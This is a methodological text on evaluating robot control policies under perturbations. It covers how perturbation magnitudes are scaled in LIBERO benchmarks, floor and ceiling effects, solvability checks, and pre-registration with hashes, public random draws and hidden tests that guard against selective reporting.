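The budget r is 2, 4 and 8 at levels 1, 2 and 3. The camera's five parameters can split it in many ways, and the table shows two of these splits at level 3. In the last column, each parameter receives 8/√5, or about 3.58 units.

| Camera parameter | Unit | Whole budget on this parameter | Equal share for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azimuth (angle around the bench) | 3.48° | 27.9° | 12.5° |
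| Elevation | 4.77° | 38.2° | 17.1° |
| Distance | 6.4 cm | 51.2 cm | 22.9 cm |
| Aim point, x | 1.95 cm | 15.6 cm | 7.0 cm |
| Aim point, y | 1.33 cm | 10.6 cm | 4.8 cm |

A level-3 camera change can be a 27.9-degree swing alone or a smaller swing combined with four other changes. Sawada and Kasahara fixed ten such combinations for each level before testing any policy. The combinations have equal length, but they are equally hard only if the policy is equally sensitive to one unit of each parameter.

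The units for the camera, lighting and image quality come from predefined physical ranges, while the unit for the robot's starting position, 2.57 cm, comes from the spacing between the 50 starting states that LIBERO supplies for each task. The position unit therefore measures how unusual a start is relative to the benchmark's own starting states, and a benchmark with more varied starts would have a larger unit.

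For actuation, the units are set using open-loop tracking error. The robot replays a fixed list of commands with and without the fault, with no policy to correct its motion, and the error is the distance between the hand's path with the fault and its path without it. The units are scaled so that r = 2, 4 and 8 produce errors of about 10, 20 and 40 mm. At r = 8, a single fault could be a gain error of 8.3%, a misalignment of 7.2 degrees or a lag of 130 milliseconds.

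Sawada and Kasahara calibrated these units on the spatial suite only. A gain error adds up over the distance travelled, so the same settings probably produce a larger deviation in the long tasks. Wording has no unit. Its first level changes vocabulary, the second also rewrites parts of the sentence, and the third also changes the sentence's overall form.

### LIBERO-RIG's ladders

In LIBERO-RIG, Cui and colleagues gave each of the 11 perturbations its own scale of five levels in physical units and did not try to use a common unit. The last column gives the success rate at level 3, averaged over the eight policies they tested on all four suites.

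| Perturbation | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Success at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera orientation | 2° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 25° | 0.596 |
| Camera position: arc, distance factor | 5°, 1.05 | 10°, 1.10 | 20°, 1.20 | 35°, 1.40 | 50°, 1.60 | 0.448 |
| Camera field of view | 2° | 5° | 8° | 12° | 18° | 0.777 |
| Wrist-camera mount | 1°, 2 mm | 2°, 5 mm | 4°, 10 mm | 8°, 20 mm | 15°, 30 mm | 0.890 |
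| Rotation of commands | 2° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 25° | 0.752 |
| Actuation gain | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.908 |
| Control rate (normally 20 Hz) | 25 Hz | 10 Hz | 50 Hz | 5 Hz | 100 Hz | 0.786 |
| Noise in reported hand pose | 0.5°, 2 mm | 1°, 5 mm | 2°, 10 mm | 4°, 20 mm | 8°, 50 mm | 0.931 |
| Robot base | 1 cm, 2° | 2 cm, 5° | 5 cm, 10° | 10 cm, 15° | 15 cm, 25° | 0.692 |
| Table height | 1 cm | 2 cm | 4 cm | 7 cm | 10 cm | 0.846 |
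| Gripper-pad size | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 0.846 |

The average success rate across policies and perturbations falls from 0.932 without a perturbation to 0.914 at level 1, 0.845 at level 2, 0.767 at level 3, 0.591 at level 4 and 0.509 at level 5. Only at level 1 is the loss within 5% of unperturbed performance, a margin that Cui and colleagues describe as a convention.

They chose small first steps so that each ladder would begin before the policies start to fail, and they don't claim that the levels match measured drift in real robots. The finding that half of all episodes fail at level 5 therefore depends on the ladders as well as the policies, and a tester who ended the camera ladder at 20 degrees would get a higher failure rate. The order of the levels can also affect the results. The control-rate ladder does not run from easy to hard, and π0.5 succeeds in 47% of episodes at level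 4 (5 Hz) but in 93% at level 5 (100 Hz). Swapping those two labels would raise π0.5's average at level 4 and lower it at level 5, even though the episodes would be the same.

### Equal numbers and equal difficulty

In LIBERO-RIG, success at level 3 ranges from 0.448 to 0.931 across perturbations, so equal level numbers don't mean equal difficulty. Cui and colleagues warn readers not to compare levels across perturbations. LIBERO-CTRL uses a common scale, but difficulty still varies between perturbations. At r = 8, the UniVLA policy succeeded in 3.8% of episodes under camera changes and 88.8% under lighting changes.

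The two benchmarks' levels don't match either. LIBERO-CTRL's largest gain error, 8.3%, would fall between levels 1 and 2 in LIBERO-RIG, but its largest camera swing, 27.9 degrees, would fall between levels 3 and 4. A policy can therefore qualify as "robust at the highest level" of gain error more easily in LIBERO-CTRL than in LIBERO-RIG.

Tracking error looks like a better basis for comparison, at least for faults in the arm's movement, but a rough calculation with LIBERO-RIG's ladders suggests that it can also mislead. Suppose the hand is meant to move a distance d in a straight line, without feedback. A gain error of g shifts the end point by g·d, and a rotation of the movement by an angle v shifts it by 2d·sin(v/2). At level 3, a gain error of 20% shifts the end point by 0.20d and a rotation of 10 degrees shifts it by 0.17d. The rotation causes the smaller open-loop error, but success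 is lower under it, at 0.752 compared with 0.908 under the gain error.

Feedback probably explains much of the difference. A hand with the wrong gain still moves towards the target, and the policy can make up the remaining distance with its next commands. Under a rotation, the corrections also go in the wrong direction. The calculation leaves out the clipping of strong commands, but clipping alone is unlikely to explain a 16-point gap.

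Difficulty depends on both the perturbation and the policy, so rescaling the ladders to be equally hard for a reference policy would not remove these differences for other policies. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 56% of episodes when the camera is moved 20 degrees and in 54% when commands are rotated 15 degrees, so the two perturbations would count as roughly equal if it were the reference. X-VLA succeeds in 18% and about 96%, respectively, and no rescaling can make these two perturbations equally hard for both policies. A common scale can still express equal physical size or equal distance from normal conditions, and a tester should state which one is meant.

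### Floors and ceilings

A perturbation can hide a real difference between two policies if it is so small that both nearly always succeed (a ceiling effect) or so large that both nearly always fail (a floor effect).

Suppose the success rate of policy A under a camera turn of m degrees is 1/(1 + e^((m − 20)/3)), and that of policy B is 1/(1 + e^((m − 15)/3)). A falls to 50% at 20 degrees and B at 15. At 17.5 degrees, A leads by 39 points, about 70% to 30%. At 5 degrees both almost always succeed, and at 30 degrees both almost always fail, so A leads by less than 3 points at either magnitude. With 100 episodes per policy, a lead of that size is about 1.4 standard errors, so a tester could easily conclude that the policies are equally robust.

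A floor can also reverse a comparison of losses. The table shows Cui and colleagues' results for the suite of long tasks with the camera moved 20 degrees.

| Policy | Unperturbed (%) | Camera moved (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 96.6 | 8.6 | 88.0 |
| MolmoAct | 74.2 | 0.0 | 74.2 |
| NORA | 66.4 | 0.0 | 66.4 |

NORA's success rate falls the least because it was the lowest before the perturbation. X-VLA's falls the most, although X-VLA is the only one of the three policies that still succeeds at all. Dividing each loss by the unperturbed success rate would restore X-VLA's advantage, but it would not separate MolmoAct from NORA, because both have a success rate of zero at this magnitude.

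Differences between levels can also be hard to measure when scores are low. When Sawada and Kasahara applied all six perturbations together, a very small policy called PredVLA succeeded in 1.2% of episodes at the mildest level. Its scores of 0.0% and 0.2% at the higher levels don't measure how much harder those levels are.

A pilot run helps the tester avoid magnitudes at which policies nearly always fail or nearly always succeed. But if the pilot includes the policies under comparison, the tester learns which magnitude favours which policy before fixing the anchor. Piloting with a different policy and then freezing the magnitudes is safer. The pilot results may still not carry over when policies differ as much as OpenVLA-OFT and X-VLA do, so there is reason to test several magnitudes.

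In a buyer's test, it is acceptable for both policies to score near the maximum at a realistic magnitude. If both succeed in 98% of episodes with the tripod turned 3 degrees, the owner has learned that either will work with a knocked tripod and can choose on price.

### Perturbations that make a task impossible

A score of zero may mean that the policies are weak or that the task has become impossible. A robot can't pick up a bowl that is out of reach, find one that no camera shows, or finish a five-second movement in two seconds. Episodes like these lower every policy's score without helping to compare the policies.

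Whether a policy can survive a perturbation of a given magnitude can depend on when the perturbation occurs. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot crossing a narrow bridge. On open ground, the robot can lose nearly all its sensor information and still recover. If it loses the same information on the bridge, it will almost certainly fall, however long it has trained.

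Their solution, designed for training, is to size each perturbation by what remains achievable. Let Q₀ be the best expected return without perturbation and Q_w the best under the worst perturbation allowed. A perturbation is acceptable for a chosen fraction α if the best policy adapted to it can still expect at least

Q_w + α(Q₀ − Q_w).

With Q₀ = 100, Q_w = 20 and α = 0.3, a suitably adapted policy must still be able to reach a return of 44. This separates hard tasks from impossible ones because the standard is the best possible policy, not the one under test. The best possible return is known only for small problems, so Schott and colleagues use a learned estimate. Their method also changes the perturbation's magnitude from state to state, so two policies that took different routes would face different magnitudes. To compare policies, a tester would do better to apply the idea once, in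 advance, to set a fixed limit.

Cui and colleagues used simpler checks. For rotated commands and gain errors, they replayed human demonstrations with the exact inverse of the fault applied to each command. Even at the highest level, the replays succeeded at 93% to 107% of their normal rate. The rates above 100% are sampling noise, since each comes from only 20 replays. The replays show that the tasks remain physically possible for a controller that knows the fault. A policy under test has to work out the fault from the arm's movements, so it could still fail for lack of information.

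Cui and colleagues used a scripted controller to check that episodes were still solvable after changes of control rate, base position and table height. It failed to confirm 30 sets of episodes, often because the controller was weak. On the suite that varies the goal, it succeeded only 58% to 68% of the time at every severity, including level 1, where every policy scored at least 83%. They therefore accepted a set as solvable if at least one tested policy reached 30% of its own unperturbed success rate, and 29 of the 30 sets met this test. The remaining set, the largest base shift in the goal suite, had 20 successes across four policies, and they call it hard but not proven unsolvable.

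One weakness of accepting a tested policy's success as proof of solvability is that it shows only that some episodes are solvable. A policy that normally succeeds in 95% of episodes needs 28.5% to pass. On a suite of ten tasks, it would reach that figure by performing normally on three tasks even if the other seven were impossible. The evidence is much stronger for 17 of the 29 sets, where some policy succeeded in more than 85% of episodes, so at most one of the ten tasks could be wholly impossible.

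A task that is solvable for one policy may also be impossible for another with different inputs. If the moved scene camera no longer shows the bowl, a policy with a wrist camera may still find it, but NORA uses only the scene camera. The standard also depends on which policies are tested. A set that every current policy fails would remain unconfirmed until a better one was tested. This matters less in LIBERO-RIG, which counts all episodes regardless of the check's result, than it would in a benchmark that used the check to exclude episodes.

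Camera changes don't affect the physics, but they can stop the policy from seeing what it needs. Cui and colleagues replayed one demonstration per task under every perturbed camera and counted an object as visible in a frame if it covered at least 15 pixels. They flagged a combination of task, condition and camera direction when an object needed for the goal was visible in fewer than 5% of the sampled frames. This gave a list of 2,017 blind episodes out of 40,000. Moving the 5% threshold anywhere between 3% and 10% changed at most 6 of the 315 flagged combinations.

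The check shows that blindness does not explain the worst camera results. With the camera moved 35 degrees, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 23% of episodes on the goal suite, where no episode was blind. Fifteen pixels may still be too few for a policy to recognise an object, especially a policy that shrinks the image first, so the true share of unusable views may be higher than 5%.

A stronger check would assess each task separately and use a controller that is not in the comparison. It could also involve training a policy further on the perturbed condition, using only the inputs available to the tested policies. If that policy succeeds, the task is solvable with those inputs, but failure may only mean that the training was inadequate.

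### Setting the workshop's numbers

In the workshop, the owner might measure the tripod's rotation for two months and find that it exceeds 2 degrees on one morning in twenty. Two degrees then becomes the anchor, and the realistic range runs from zero to the stop at 3 degrees. Further magnitudes of 5, 10 and 20 degrees would show how much margin each policy has if someone replaces the tripod with a looser one. The owner should check that the bowl stays in view at 20 degrees and label the results in degrees, because "mild" and "severe" would mean something different on another bench.

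## Recording and freezing the test specification

The workshop's owner now has an operator, an anchor of 2 degrees and a realistic range of 0 to 3 degrees. Before running the test, the owner should record these and all remaining choices in a form that other people can check.

### What to freeze, and in what order

The order matters because a late choice can undo an early one. If the tester draws the test episodes before the policies are final, a developer can still adjust a policy to suit those episodes. The following order avoids this.

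1. Save both policies. A trained policy's weights sit in a file called a checkpoint, and the tester records a hash of that file, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a set of pre-registered tests on neural networks that model fluids, the first study identified its checkpoints only by run name. The later two recorded a hash of every checkpoint, which is safer because a name can end up on a different file. The record also needs the settings outside the file, such as how many actions the robot executes per observation. A hand-written comparator needs the same treatment.
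2. Fix the operator code and the simulator version. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), a study of automated strategy search, added automated tests to its frozen plan. They checked that the code contained exactly the planned cells and that each cell differed from its reference only in the declared respect.
3. Set the magnitudes. If they depend on a pilot, the tester can register in two parts, as in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026). Part A, frozen before the pilot, listed the candidate settings and the criteria for choosing among them. Part B, frozen after it, held the chosen settings, which a program read directly from the pilot's results.
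4. Choose the metric, the predicted direction, the statistical test and the decision rule. The plan in *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) also contained a ready-written claim for each possible outcome, so nobody could soften the wording of a bad result later.
5. Write the rules for exclusions, crashes and stopping.
6. Write the analysis code and try it on data from outside the test. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), a study of agents that modify themselves, the script that printed the verdict did not match the registered rule. The researchers corrected it 42 seconds after committing the verdict. The written rule settled which version counted, but a trial run would have caught the mismatch earlier.
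7. Register all of this with a date that somebody else can confirm.
8. Draw the starting states and random seeds, and write them into the manifest.
9. Run every episode in the manifest and publish the output unchanged.

A tester can check partway through whether the sample is large enough without learning which condition is performing better. *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (2026), a study of programs for computer-aided design, ran such a check before calculating the direction or significance of any difference.

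The registration should also state how much weight each result will have. *Readable Is Not Steerable* labels its results as confirmatory or post hoc, and divides the confirmatory ones into those that decide the verdict, those that have a rule but do not affect it, and those that are only descriptive. An analysis chosen after seeing the results is post hoc even if it uses the sealed test data.

### A specimen registration

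The registration below is invented, including its numbers and hashes.

| Item | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Camera-turn test of policies A and B, 14 September 2026 |
| Policy | A: checkpoint with SHA-256 hash beginning 4c91e07a; 8 actions per observation |
| Comparator | B: checkpoint with SHA-256 hash beginning d2065bf3; 5 actions per observation |
| Task | Put the bowl on the plate, in a simulated copy of the workshop bench |
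| Operator | Turn the tripod camera about a vertical axis through its lens, from before the first observation until the episode ends. The wrist camera, joint readings and instruction stay the same. |
| Code | Simulator, operator and analysis code: archive with SHA-256 hash beginning 77aa19c4 |
| Anchor | 2 degrees, which the real tripod exceeded on 3 of 60 mornings. Half the episodes turn left and half right. |
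| Realistic range | 0 to 3 degrees |
| Other magnitudes | 0, 3, 5, 10 and 20 degrees, for exploration only |
| Starting states and seeds | 400 for the anchor and 100 for each other magnitude, drawn from a numbered list of 2,000 using the first public random number published after 12:00 UTC on 15 September. Both policies use the same ones. |
| Metric | Success: the bowl rests on the plate within 30 simulated seconds |
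| Prediction | A succeeds more often than B at the anchor (probability 70%) |
| Statistical test | Two-sided sign test on the 400 pairs of episodes, at the 5% level |
| Decision rule | If the test is significant, report the policy with more successes as better. Otherwise report "no difference shown". |
| Exclusions | None |
| Crashes | Rerun the episode once with the same starting state and seed. Count a second crash as a failure. |
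| Stopping | Finish all 400 pairs before calculating any success rate |

The sign test compares policies A and B in pairs of episodes that begin from the same starting state, and ignores pairs in which both succeed or both fail. If A's true success rate is 90% and B's is 82%, and their failures are independent, the test will detect the difference about 90% of the time with 400 pairs.

Suppose that A alone succeeds from 44 starting states and B alone from 26. Two equally good policies would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, so the verdict is that A is better. Now suppose that one of A's 44 successes came on a rerun after a crash. Without the specification's line about crashes, a tester could drop that pair, which would change the count to 43 to 26, raise the probability to just over 5%, and change the verdict to "no difference shown".

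### What each kind of proof shows

A reader of the finished report cannot verify the date of the attached registration unless the tester has added proof of it. The usual kinds of proof establish different things.

| Means | What a reader can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Dated document | The wording of the plan | Whether the date is true, and whether the author edited the text later |
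| Version-control commit | The content and order of the changes in the published history | The dates, and whether the author rebuilt the history |
| Hash | That a file is identical to the one the author hashed | When the author hashed it |
| Third-party registry or timestamp | That the plan, or its hash, existed by a certain time | Whether anyone had already run the test |
| Manifest of every episode | That the results cover every planned episode, with the stated parameters | Whether the author had already run the same episodes |
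| Public random draw after the freeze | That nobody could have picked out those episodes beforehand | Whether the author had run similar ones, or made several draws |

SHA-256, the most common hash, turns a file of any size into a number, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in a plan produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. *Located but Not Releasable* used the older MD5 for its criteria. Since 2004, researchers have known how to build two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a dishonest author could prepare two plans and later produce whichever suited the results. Nothing suggests that anyone did so there, but SHA-256 prevents it and is just as easy to use.

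In the calibration study with the two-part registration, the protocol listed the SHA-256 hash of every frozen file, so the protocol's own hash covered the whole test. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a plan that had its own hash in its header, and an automatic check recalculated that hash at every commit. Writing a hash into a file changes the file, so the calculation must leave out the header line, and readers must have instructions for doing the same.

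A manifest is more useful than a seed and a description, because it doesn't depend on a random-number generator behaving identically on another computer. One row might give episode 217, starting state 1384, a seed and a turn of 2 degrees to the left. Sawada and Kasahara's fixed combinations of camera parameters serve the same purpose. The owner's manifest would have 1,800 rows, 800 at the anchor and 200 at each of the other five magnitudes. If the published results had only 1,793 rows, a reader could tell which seven episodes were missing.

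### Why an author's own date is weak evidence

Version-control systems such as Git store a date with each saved version, or commit. The date comes from the author's computer, and anyone can set its clock back. Each commit's identifier is a hash that also covers the previous commit, so changing an old commit changes every later identifier. But if the repository is private, the author can rebuild the entire history with new dates, and no outsider has a copy to compare it with.

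*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) points out that its hashes prove that its plans are unchanged but don't show when the researchers wrote them, and that the evidence for the order of events is commit dates from the author's machine. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) gives one plan's freeze time to the second, 09:16:03 UTC on 26 October 2026, but only a private repository records it. *Layered Mutability* calls its own registration "self-asserted" for the same reason. For its next study, the researchers intend to send the plan's hash to a public timestamp service before the run begins.

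An independent date from a public registry can show that the plan came before the published run, but not that it came before every run. A tester could run the whole comparison on Monday night, register the winning plan on Tuesday and repeat the run on Wednesday, and every date would be true. At 30 seconds each, the 800 anchor episodes take under seven hours. In a deterministic simulator with the same seeds, Wednesday's results would match Monday's exactly.

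Records from the run itself provide limited evidence that the plan came first. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), each log contains the version of the code that produced it, and a published manifest lists the logs' hashes. To backdate a plan after the published run, someone would have to fabricate logs of runs that lasted hours. However, a discarded earlier run would leave no trace in the logs.

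Software locks guard mainly against mistakes. In the two later studies of *Readable Is Not Steerable*, the loader opened a test set only if the frozen script requested it and the registration was committed and unmodified. This prevents colleagues from looking at the test data by accident, but whoever wrote the lock can remove it.

Better evidence requires something the tester could not have had before registering. This can be data generated after registration, a random number nobody could predict, or a test someone else has kept hidden.

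### Freezing the controller before drawing the tasks

Vatsa and Eiers (2026) used a public random number in this way in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*. They built controllers for a customer-support agent that helps people repair their phone service. In their design, which they call a Bellman language model, a controller picks the agent's next step from a few facts about the conversation, and a language model writes only the replies that those facts don't determine. They compared this with the same language model working alone. Another language model simulates the customer, whose phone or line has one or more faults.

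Before building any controller, Vatsa and Eiers set aside 495 tasks for testing and another 501 out-of-distribution tasks, each with a type of fault missing from the training tasks. They then followed the same procedure for each controller.

1. They froze the controller and hashed its code.
2. They took a number from the public randomness beacon of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and used it to draw the test tasks.
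3. Within a minute of the draw, they committed the hash, the drawn tasks and the analysis plan to a public repository.
4. They ran the test.
5. If the test revealed a flaw, they put the repair into a new controller, froze that and drew new tasks for it. The earlier results stood.

Vatsa and Eiers recorded the freeze for the third controller at 19:58:29 UTC on 9 October 2026. The rule called for the first random number published at least 60 seconds later, which appeared at 20:00:00. They committed the registration at 20:00:40 and started the runs at 20:00:51. GitHub, which hosts the repository, keeps its own record of when files arrive, and they report that the record confirms their commit times.

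The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-27B, the smaller of their two language models.

| Test | Controller | Tasks | Solved by the model alone | Solved with the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set 1 | First | 114 | 52 | 94 |
| Test set 2 | Second | 114 | 31 | 102 |
| Test set 3 | Third | 114 | 33 | 109 |
| Unseen faults 1 | First | 60 | 22 | 42 |
| Unseen faults 2 | Third | 60, three attempts each | 67.2% of attempts | 97.8% of attempts |

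The new draws matter because Vatsa and Eiers built each controller after studying where the previous one had failed. Testing the second controller on test set 1 again would have scored it partly on conversations they had just repaired. But new draws use up tasks quickly. An earlier controller had already used 114 of the 495, and only 39 remained after the third test set. The rise from 94 to 109 doesn't measure the repairs alone, because the mix of tasks also changed. Test set 1 included the last 34 tasks about mobile data, and the later sets contain only picture messaging.

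Their appendix also lists the slips. For test set 1, the random number came out 47 seconds before they hashed the controller, and the runs started 28 seconds before they committed the registration. For test set 2, the first random number came out 3 seconds before the freeze, so they drew again using a later number before running anything. Service failures left many conversations without an outcome. In test set 1, this happened to 114 conversations with the larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, working alone, and they reran 84 of them although they had registered no rule for reruns; the last registration in the table had one. When NIST's beacon stopped for five hours before a test on another benchmark, they recorded a dated amendment and used a different public source of random numbers, drand.

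These gaps are all too short for anyone to have studied a hundred tasks and rewritten a controller. A lost file was a more serious problem. In a test on failed software builds, they hashed one controller and later edited the same file into its successor, so they still have the hash but no original file to check against it. For the same domain, they also registered forecasts for build failures that had not yet been collected, which is one way to use future data.

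The procedure still has a weakness. Because they published the hash after the draw, an outsider can confirm that the tasks were unknown before 20:00:00 and that everything was public by 20:00:40, but not that this was the only draw. A less honest team could make a draw from each number the beacon produced over an hour and register only the one with the easiest tasks. This would have gained little for test set 3, since 114 of the 153 remaining tasks were going to be in the set anyway. It would have mattered more for the second set of unseen faults, which took 60 of 441. They could easily prevent this by publishing the hash and the plan first and naming a future random number, as the specimen registration does.

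A random draw also prevents biased selection only of the things it draws. Drawing the episodes at random keeps the owner of the workshop from picking lucky ones. But the owner could still have chosen 2 degrees as the anchor after running other starting states there many times and learning which policy usually wins.

### Who may see the test

Freezing a test doesn't settle whether the people who build the policies may study it. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009) showed in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* that a program can score well on a single public environment without learning anything. Researchers already know the best policy for Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, so a "learning algorithm" that starts with that policy and never changes it would beat every program that actually learns. Their remedy,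 first used in a 2008 competition, was to define a set of environments Θ and a probability distribution over it, and to draw a new environment for each run.

Two years later, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues set out three versions of this idea in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011). The versions differ in what the designer of an agent is allowed to know. The researchers don't think real designers cheat, but they assume a designer who wants only the best score, because a method that withstands a selfish designer also protects an honest one from unconscious bias.

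In the open methodology, the designer knows the distribution and can practise on any number of draws from it. The evaluator then tests the agent on new draws. For the workshop, everyone would know that camera turns are drawn uniformly from 0 to 3 degrees, but not which turns the test will contain. A designer can therefore fit the policy only to the range, and doing so is a fault only if the range is wrong. If tripods in use slip by up to 6 degrees, a policy specialised for 0 to 3 will score well on the test but perform worse in use.

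The secret methodology guards against this by hiding the distribution. The designer receives a fixed set of practice environments, say 25 recorded camera positions, and must guess how far the test positions might differ from these. Someone other than the designer has to run the test, and the distribution has to stay hidden for as long as anyone wants to compare new agents on it. Whiteson and colleagues consider this feasible for a competition, where all the agents take the test at about the same time, and probably infeasible for tracking progress over years.

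The meta-generalised methodology is meant to avoid secrecy by making the distribution itself random. For example, everyone might know that the largest possible turn lies somewhere between 1 and 30 degrees. The evaluator draws a limit from that range, tests the agent on a series of turns within the limit, then draws another limit and repeats. An agent that learns during the test can work out the current limit. The method requires many trials, perhaps too many to be practical. It is also less useful for a policy that doesn't learn between episodes. For such a policy, it amounts to an open test with a wider range, because the average score depends only on how often each turn occurs overall, not on how the evaluator groups the turns.

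Whiteson and colleagues tested the open version on an adaptive form of tile coding, which would look pointless in a single environment. Tile coding divides the range of each sensor reading into tiles and learns a value for each tile, so the programmer must know the range in advance. Their adaptive agent stretched its tiles whenever a reading fell outside the range seen so far. A baseline agent used one fixed range wide enough for every environment, and a "cheater" agent received the exact range for each environment.

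The experiments used varied versions of three standard tasks, with random disturbances to the car's or robot's motion, rescaled and distorted readings, and sometimes a random start. On a single fixed task, a programmer could find the right range by experiment, and adapting would bring no advantage. For each kind of agent (adaptive, baseline and cheater), 3,024 configurations were tried on 25 practice environments, and the best one went on to a test on 100 new environments per task. The adaptive agent beat the baseline on all three tasks and roughly matched the cheater.

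They say they designed the distribution to favour the adaptive agent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a varied test can reveal an ability that a fixed test would miss, but it is not evidence that range-adaptive tile coding is useful in practice. It also shows that whoever designs a distribution can strongly influence the result, even when every draw from it is random.

The choice of metric can also change which configuration wins. When the three tasks were pooled, the adaptive configuration with the highest average score was significantly worse than another when the two were compared by how often each won in the same environment. Different tasks have different score scales, so one task can dominate an average. Even with an open distribution, a tester could still choose the winner if the metric were left unspecified.

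### Hidden changes from a separate team

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a large secret test of this kind between 2019 and 2023. In its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), DARPA complained that researchers usually invented the unexpected changes for their own systems. It instead paid some teams to write software that generated these changes and others to build agents that could cope with them. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, count ten agent teams and six evaluation teams, with a firewall between the two groups. The tests covered recognition tasks and games such as Monopoly, Angry Birds and Minecraft.

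Each trial began under normal conditions, and at a point unknown to the agent the evaluators introduced a change. They compared the agent with a baseline that had no means of handling novelty, using two ratios:

NRP = (agent's score after the change) / (baseline's score before it)

PTI = (agent's score after) / (agent's score after + baseline's score after)

If the baseline wins 75% of games before the change and 40% after it, and the agent wins 60% after it, NRP is 0.80 and PTI is 0.60. The agent wins less often than the baseline did before the change, but more often than the baseline does after it.

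*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes a library of about 45 to 50 changes to Monopoly. The evaluators kept the generator secret but published an example generator for practice. They also periodically released small sets of changes they had already used, which helped the agent teams improve but left fewer changes hidden. Even with the generator secret, the evaluators had to rely on the teams not to exploit accidental cues in the software.

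One agent team's results suggest why the separation was worthwhile. In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), each trial consisted of 100 games against three standard opponents, with a change that began during one of the games and lasted for the rest of the trial. The team's agent won 76.5% of games without any change, compared with 63.6% for its best competitor, and it stayed ahead in eight of the nine groups of changes. But in the hardest group of "class" changes, it won only 28.9% to the competitor's 43.2%. A team that designed its own test might not have thought of that group, or could have left it out.

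Holder and colleagues consider it essential to hide the changes and the schemes behind them, but report that doing so made it difficult for peer reviewers to verify the results. By contrast, anyone can look up Vatsa and Eiers's drawn tasks and random numbers, including developers who could use them to get a high score.

An evaluator can publish a hash of the hidden manifest before the contest and the manifest itself afterwards. Entrants can't prepare for the perturbations, and readers can later confirm that the evaluator didn't alter them after seeing the entries. The manifest should include a long random string. Without one, an entrant who knew that the test used one of 5 operators at one of 20 magnitudes could hash all 100 possible files and find the match. Once the manifest is public, the next contest needs a new hidden test.

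## What pre-registration secures in practice

Pre-registration came from medicine and psychology. A frozen plan helps readers only if the researchers keep to it after seeing the results, or report where they departed from it. Three 2026 studies of learned controllers published enough detail about their plans for readers to judge whether they did.

### From clinical trials to machine learning

A drug company that ran ten trials and published only the two favourable ones could make a useless drug look effective, because outsiders wouldn't know about the other eight. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and in 2005 a group of leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had started without being registered.

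Psychologists took up pre-registration in the 2010s, after many published findings failed to replicate. These failures arose partly because researchers often chose their outcomes, exclusions and statistical tests while looking at the data. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers now enter these choices in advance on websites such as OSF and AsPredicted, which produce a time-stamped document. The researcher can publish it at once or keep it private until the study is ready.

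A small trial of pre-registration in computer vision in 2019 led to a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in December 2020. The workshop's proposal, *The pre-registration experiment*, argues that the field rewards beating the best published score, so negative results go unreported and other groups waste time repeating them. *The pre-registration workshop*, the proposal for a follow-up workshop, explains the format. Researchers submit a protocol without results, reviewers judge the reasoning and the design, and the experiments begin after acceptance.

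Hofman and colleagues proposed a lighter procedure without reviewers. The researcher registers the question, the outcome, the metric and the baselines before training any model, then registers again before opening the test data. Their example is a model that predicts how often people will share a social media post. The model is close to 100% accurate at predicting whether a post will reach 10 shares, mainly because few posts do, but it explains only about 35% of the variation in how many shares posts get. A researcher who tried both could report only the first result and present it as a success.

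The three 2026 studies took a similar route. The researchers wrote and dated their own plans, and no reviewer approved them before the experiments.

### Confirmatory and exploratory analysis

A confirmatory analysis tests a prediction using a rule set before the data existed. An exploratory analysis searches the data for patterns that nobody had predicted. Researchers find most new ideas through exploration, but the data that suggested an idea can't also test it. *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile* (Nosek, Beck and colleagues, 2019) adds that researchers can plan an exploration too. For example, the workshop owner has no prediction for the extra camera angles of 10 and 20 degrees, but the registration commits the owner to running them, so nobody can leave out an angle because its result is awkward.

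*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) reports an exploratory finding and a registered test of it that followed in less than a day. Malili trained simulated robot arms on human demonstrations with random errors added to the reported position of an object. A policy trained this way learns to rely less on the reported position. Malili measured how strongly it still reacts to a change in that position, as a fraction α of the reaction of a policy trained without the added errors.

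While analysing another test, Malili noticed that policies with a low α failed more often. On a can-moving task, one type of policy succeeded in 88% of episodes after training with 6 mm errors and in 22% after training with 24 mm errors. To test the pattern, Malili trained new policies with errors of 9 and 18 mm, measured their α and recorded predicted success rates of 76.0% and 40.2% before running any episodes. The registered rule required both predictions to be within 15 points of the observed rates and to be more accurate overall than a constant guess of 58.3%. The observed rates were 75.8% and 37.5%.

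### Pilots and validity controls

A pilot is a small run that researchers do before the main test to check equipment or choose settings. It does no harm if its episodes don't count towards the result and researchers have set the rule for using it beforehand.

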